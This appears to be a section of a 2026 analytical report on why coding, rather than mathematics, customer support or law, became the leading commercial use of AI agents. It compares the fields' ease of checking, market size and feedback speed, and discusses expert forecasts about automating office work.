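In September, Anthropic began combining Cowork with its chatbot, as it announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*. The merger will make it harder for outsiders to tell how much of Claude's growth comes from office agents.

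Cowork is good evidence that the scaffold of a coding agent works for other jobs. It is weaker evidence that training on code was enough, because labs were also paying to train models for those jobs. According to *Where Enterprises are Actually Adopting AI* (Tan, 2026), labs were working specifically on spreadsheets, financial tasks and operating older software by April 2026. They would have little reason to pay for that work if getting better at coding gave models the same skills.

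### Why mathematics did not take over

If labs competed on coding mainly because computers can check it, mathematics should have been an even better choice. A computer can check a numerical answer almost instantly. It can also check a proof written in a language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. This doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting, but it does rule out invalid proofs, whereas a faulty program can pass its tests if nobody thought to test the case where it fails.

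Unit tests are less reliable. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which trained small models to choose the best of several solutions, found larger gains in mathematics than in code and attributed part of the difference to noisy tests. Training on mathematics also made the models better at choosing code, but training on code helped little with mathematics. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on mathematics usually lowered scores for writing code. The two studies trained different skills, so neither settles which subject is better for general training.

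Labs did compete on mathematics. OpenAI presented o1 largely as an advance in that field, and DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics as well as code. By 2026 the results included proofs of major open problems. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

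Very few businesses pay for proofs. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving problems for which no fast method is known. This matters greatly to theorists and may save some programmers from looking for a method that does not exist, but it gives companies nothing new to sell. Once someone publishes a proof, everyone else can use it for free, whereas a company has to pay for new changes to its software every week.

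By a rough calculation, mathematical research is a much smaller market for AI than coding. If 100,000 people worldwide did mathematical research and each spent as much on AI as a typical Claude Code user, they would spend about $324 million a year, or about 1% of what businesses spent on AI for coding in 2026. The figure of 100,000 is an assumption, but the real number would have to be about 100 times higher to match spending on coding. Engineers, banks and insurers use far more mathematics than universities do, but they usually need it inside a working program, and money spent on an AI tool that writes the program counts as spending on coding.

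### Four fields compared

Customer support and law help separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of a large market.

| Field | Cost of checking | Size of market | Speed of user feedback | Use in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Low; tests run automatically but miss some faults | $34.0 billion a year in 2026 | Minutes to hours | High; most experiments need code |
| Mathematics | Very low for numerical answers and Lean proofs | Probably under $1 billion | Quick for an error, often years for a theorem's usefulness | Some; helps with theory and new methods |
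| Customer support | Fairly low; companies already track resolved requests and satisfaction | About $630 million in 2025, when coding was $4 billion | Minutes to days | Very little |
| Law | High; a lawyer has to read the work | At least $200 million a year | Days for a lawyer's corrections, months or years for a court's decision | Very little |

The entries for feedback and AI research are judgements, not measurements. The 2025 figures are Menlo Ventures estimates, which SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* reproduced. The support figure covers a category called "customer success". The figure for law is the annual revenue Tan reported for one startup, Harvey, so the whole market is larger.

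Easy checking was not sufficient, since mathematics is easier to check than coding and yet produced no comparable business. Customer support comes closer to coding, with clear measures of success and quick feedback. Tan also points out that an agent can pass a difficult request to a person, which makes a trial fairly safe. But support staff cost less than programmers and companies often outsource the work, so automating an hour of it saves less money. Progress in support also does little to help a lab build its next model.

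AI products could also find a market where work was hard to check. Harvey grew quickly even though, by Tan's account, the best models still lost to human lawyers more often than they won in OpenAI's tests. Lawyers could use its drafts because they checked the work themselves. Healthcare is also hard to check automatically, yet Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $3.7 billion on AI applications for it in 2026. Customers can check the output when the work is valuable enough, but training a model takes far more expert judgements than a lab could afford to buy.

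Coding is the only one of the four fields that does well in every column. With only four fields and one winner, the table cannot show how much each property contributed, but it is evidence against any explanation that relies on automatic tests alone.

### Is coding a special case?

In February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published an essay predicting that within one to five years, or even sooner, law, finance, medicine and other professions would go through what programmers had just experienced. Tens of millions of people viewed the essay. In *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, Fortune's AI editor Jeremy Kahn (2026) expected AI to transform office work by 2029, but thought full automation would take much longer to reach other professions than Shumer claimed.

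Kahn argued that other professions have no equivalent of a compiler, which rejects badly formed code, and that there are no unit tests for a treatment plan. Labs were paying companies such as Mercor to recruit accountants, lawyers and doctors to judge AI's work, which suggests that automatic checks were not available. Large organisations also have old systems, security rules and regulators, so they often cannot give an agent the access it needs. Reviewers pay less attention as errors become rarer.

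Kahn's main numbers come from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. Models had matched human experts on it overall, but the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He concluded that an automatic check might be wrong in a third of cases.

Disagreement is not the same as error, however. Suppose that one of two answers is always better and that each expert independently recognises it with probability *a*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

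**a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71, so a ≈ 0.82**

On these assumptions, the grader would have to be right about 75% of the time to agree with such experts 66% of the time. An error rate of about 25% is far too high for a hospital to rely on, but only moderately worse than a human expert's. If some tasks have no clearly better answer, part of the disagreement is not error.

Experts disagree about code too. The maintainers in METR's review approved only 68% of the human fixes that their projects had already accepted. Coding stands out mainly because automatic tests can quickly reject code that doesn't work, but judging whether working code is good can be nearly as subjective as judging a legal brief.

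Evidence since February supports parts of both views. According to Tan, who works for the investment firm a16z, the best models' results on GDPval rose by nearly 20% in accounting and auditing and by nearly 30% in police and detective work between late 2025 and April 2026. But she notes that revenue had not followed in many fields where models scored well. She blames some of the same obstacles as Kahn, including regulation, the need to coordinate many people, and results that are hard to verify.

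The office tasks that Ritchie and colleagues used weaken Kahn's claim about unit tests. Each task had a script that checked the finished files and records, so at least some office work can be tested automatically if someone pays to write the tests. But even after training, the model fully completed only 11 of 40 new tasks of the same kind, up from four. Much stronger models also fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own daily work in November.

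By September 2026 no other field had repeated coding's commercial growth. Menlo Ventures estimated that coding and chatbots still accounted for 76% of business spending on AI applications. Kahn's forecast has held up so far, but only ten months have passed, and Shumer's prediction allowed up to five years.

Fortune (2026) reported a talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, in which Narayanan divided most office work, including programming, into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it. He thought that agents were shortening only the middle part, about a third of the job. Even if that part took no time, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. He also expected the other two parts to grow, because people start more projects when each is easier to build. His argument would fit Chen and Stratton's finding that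 companies using coding agents did not finish significantly more work.
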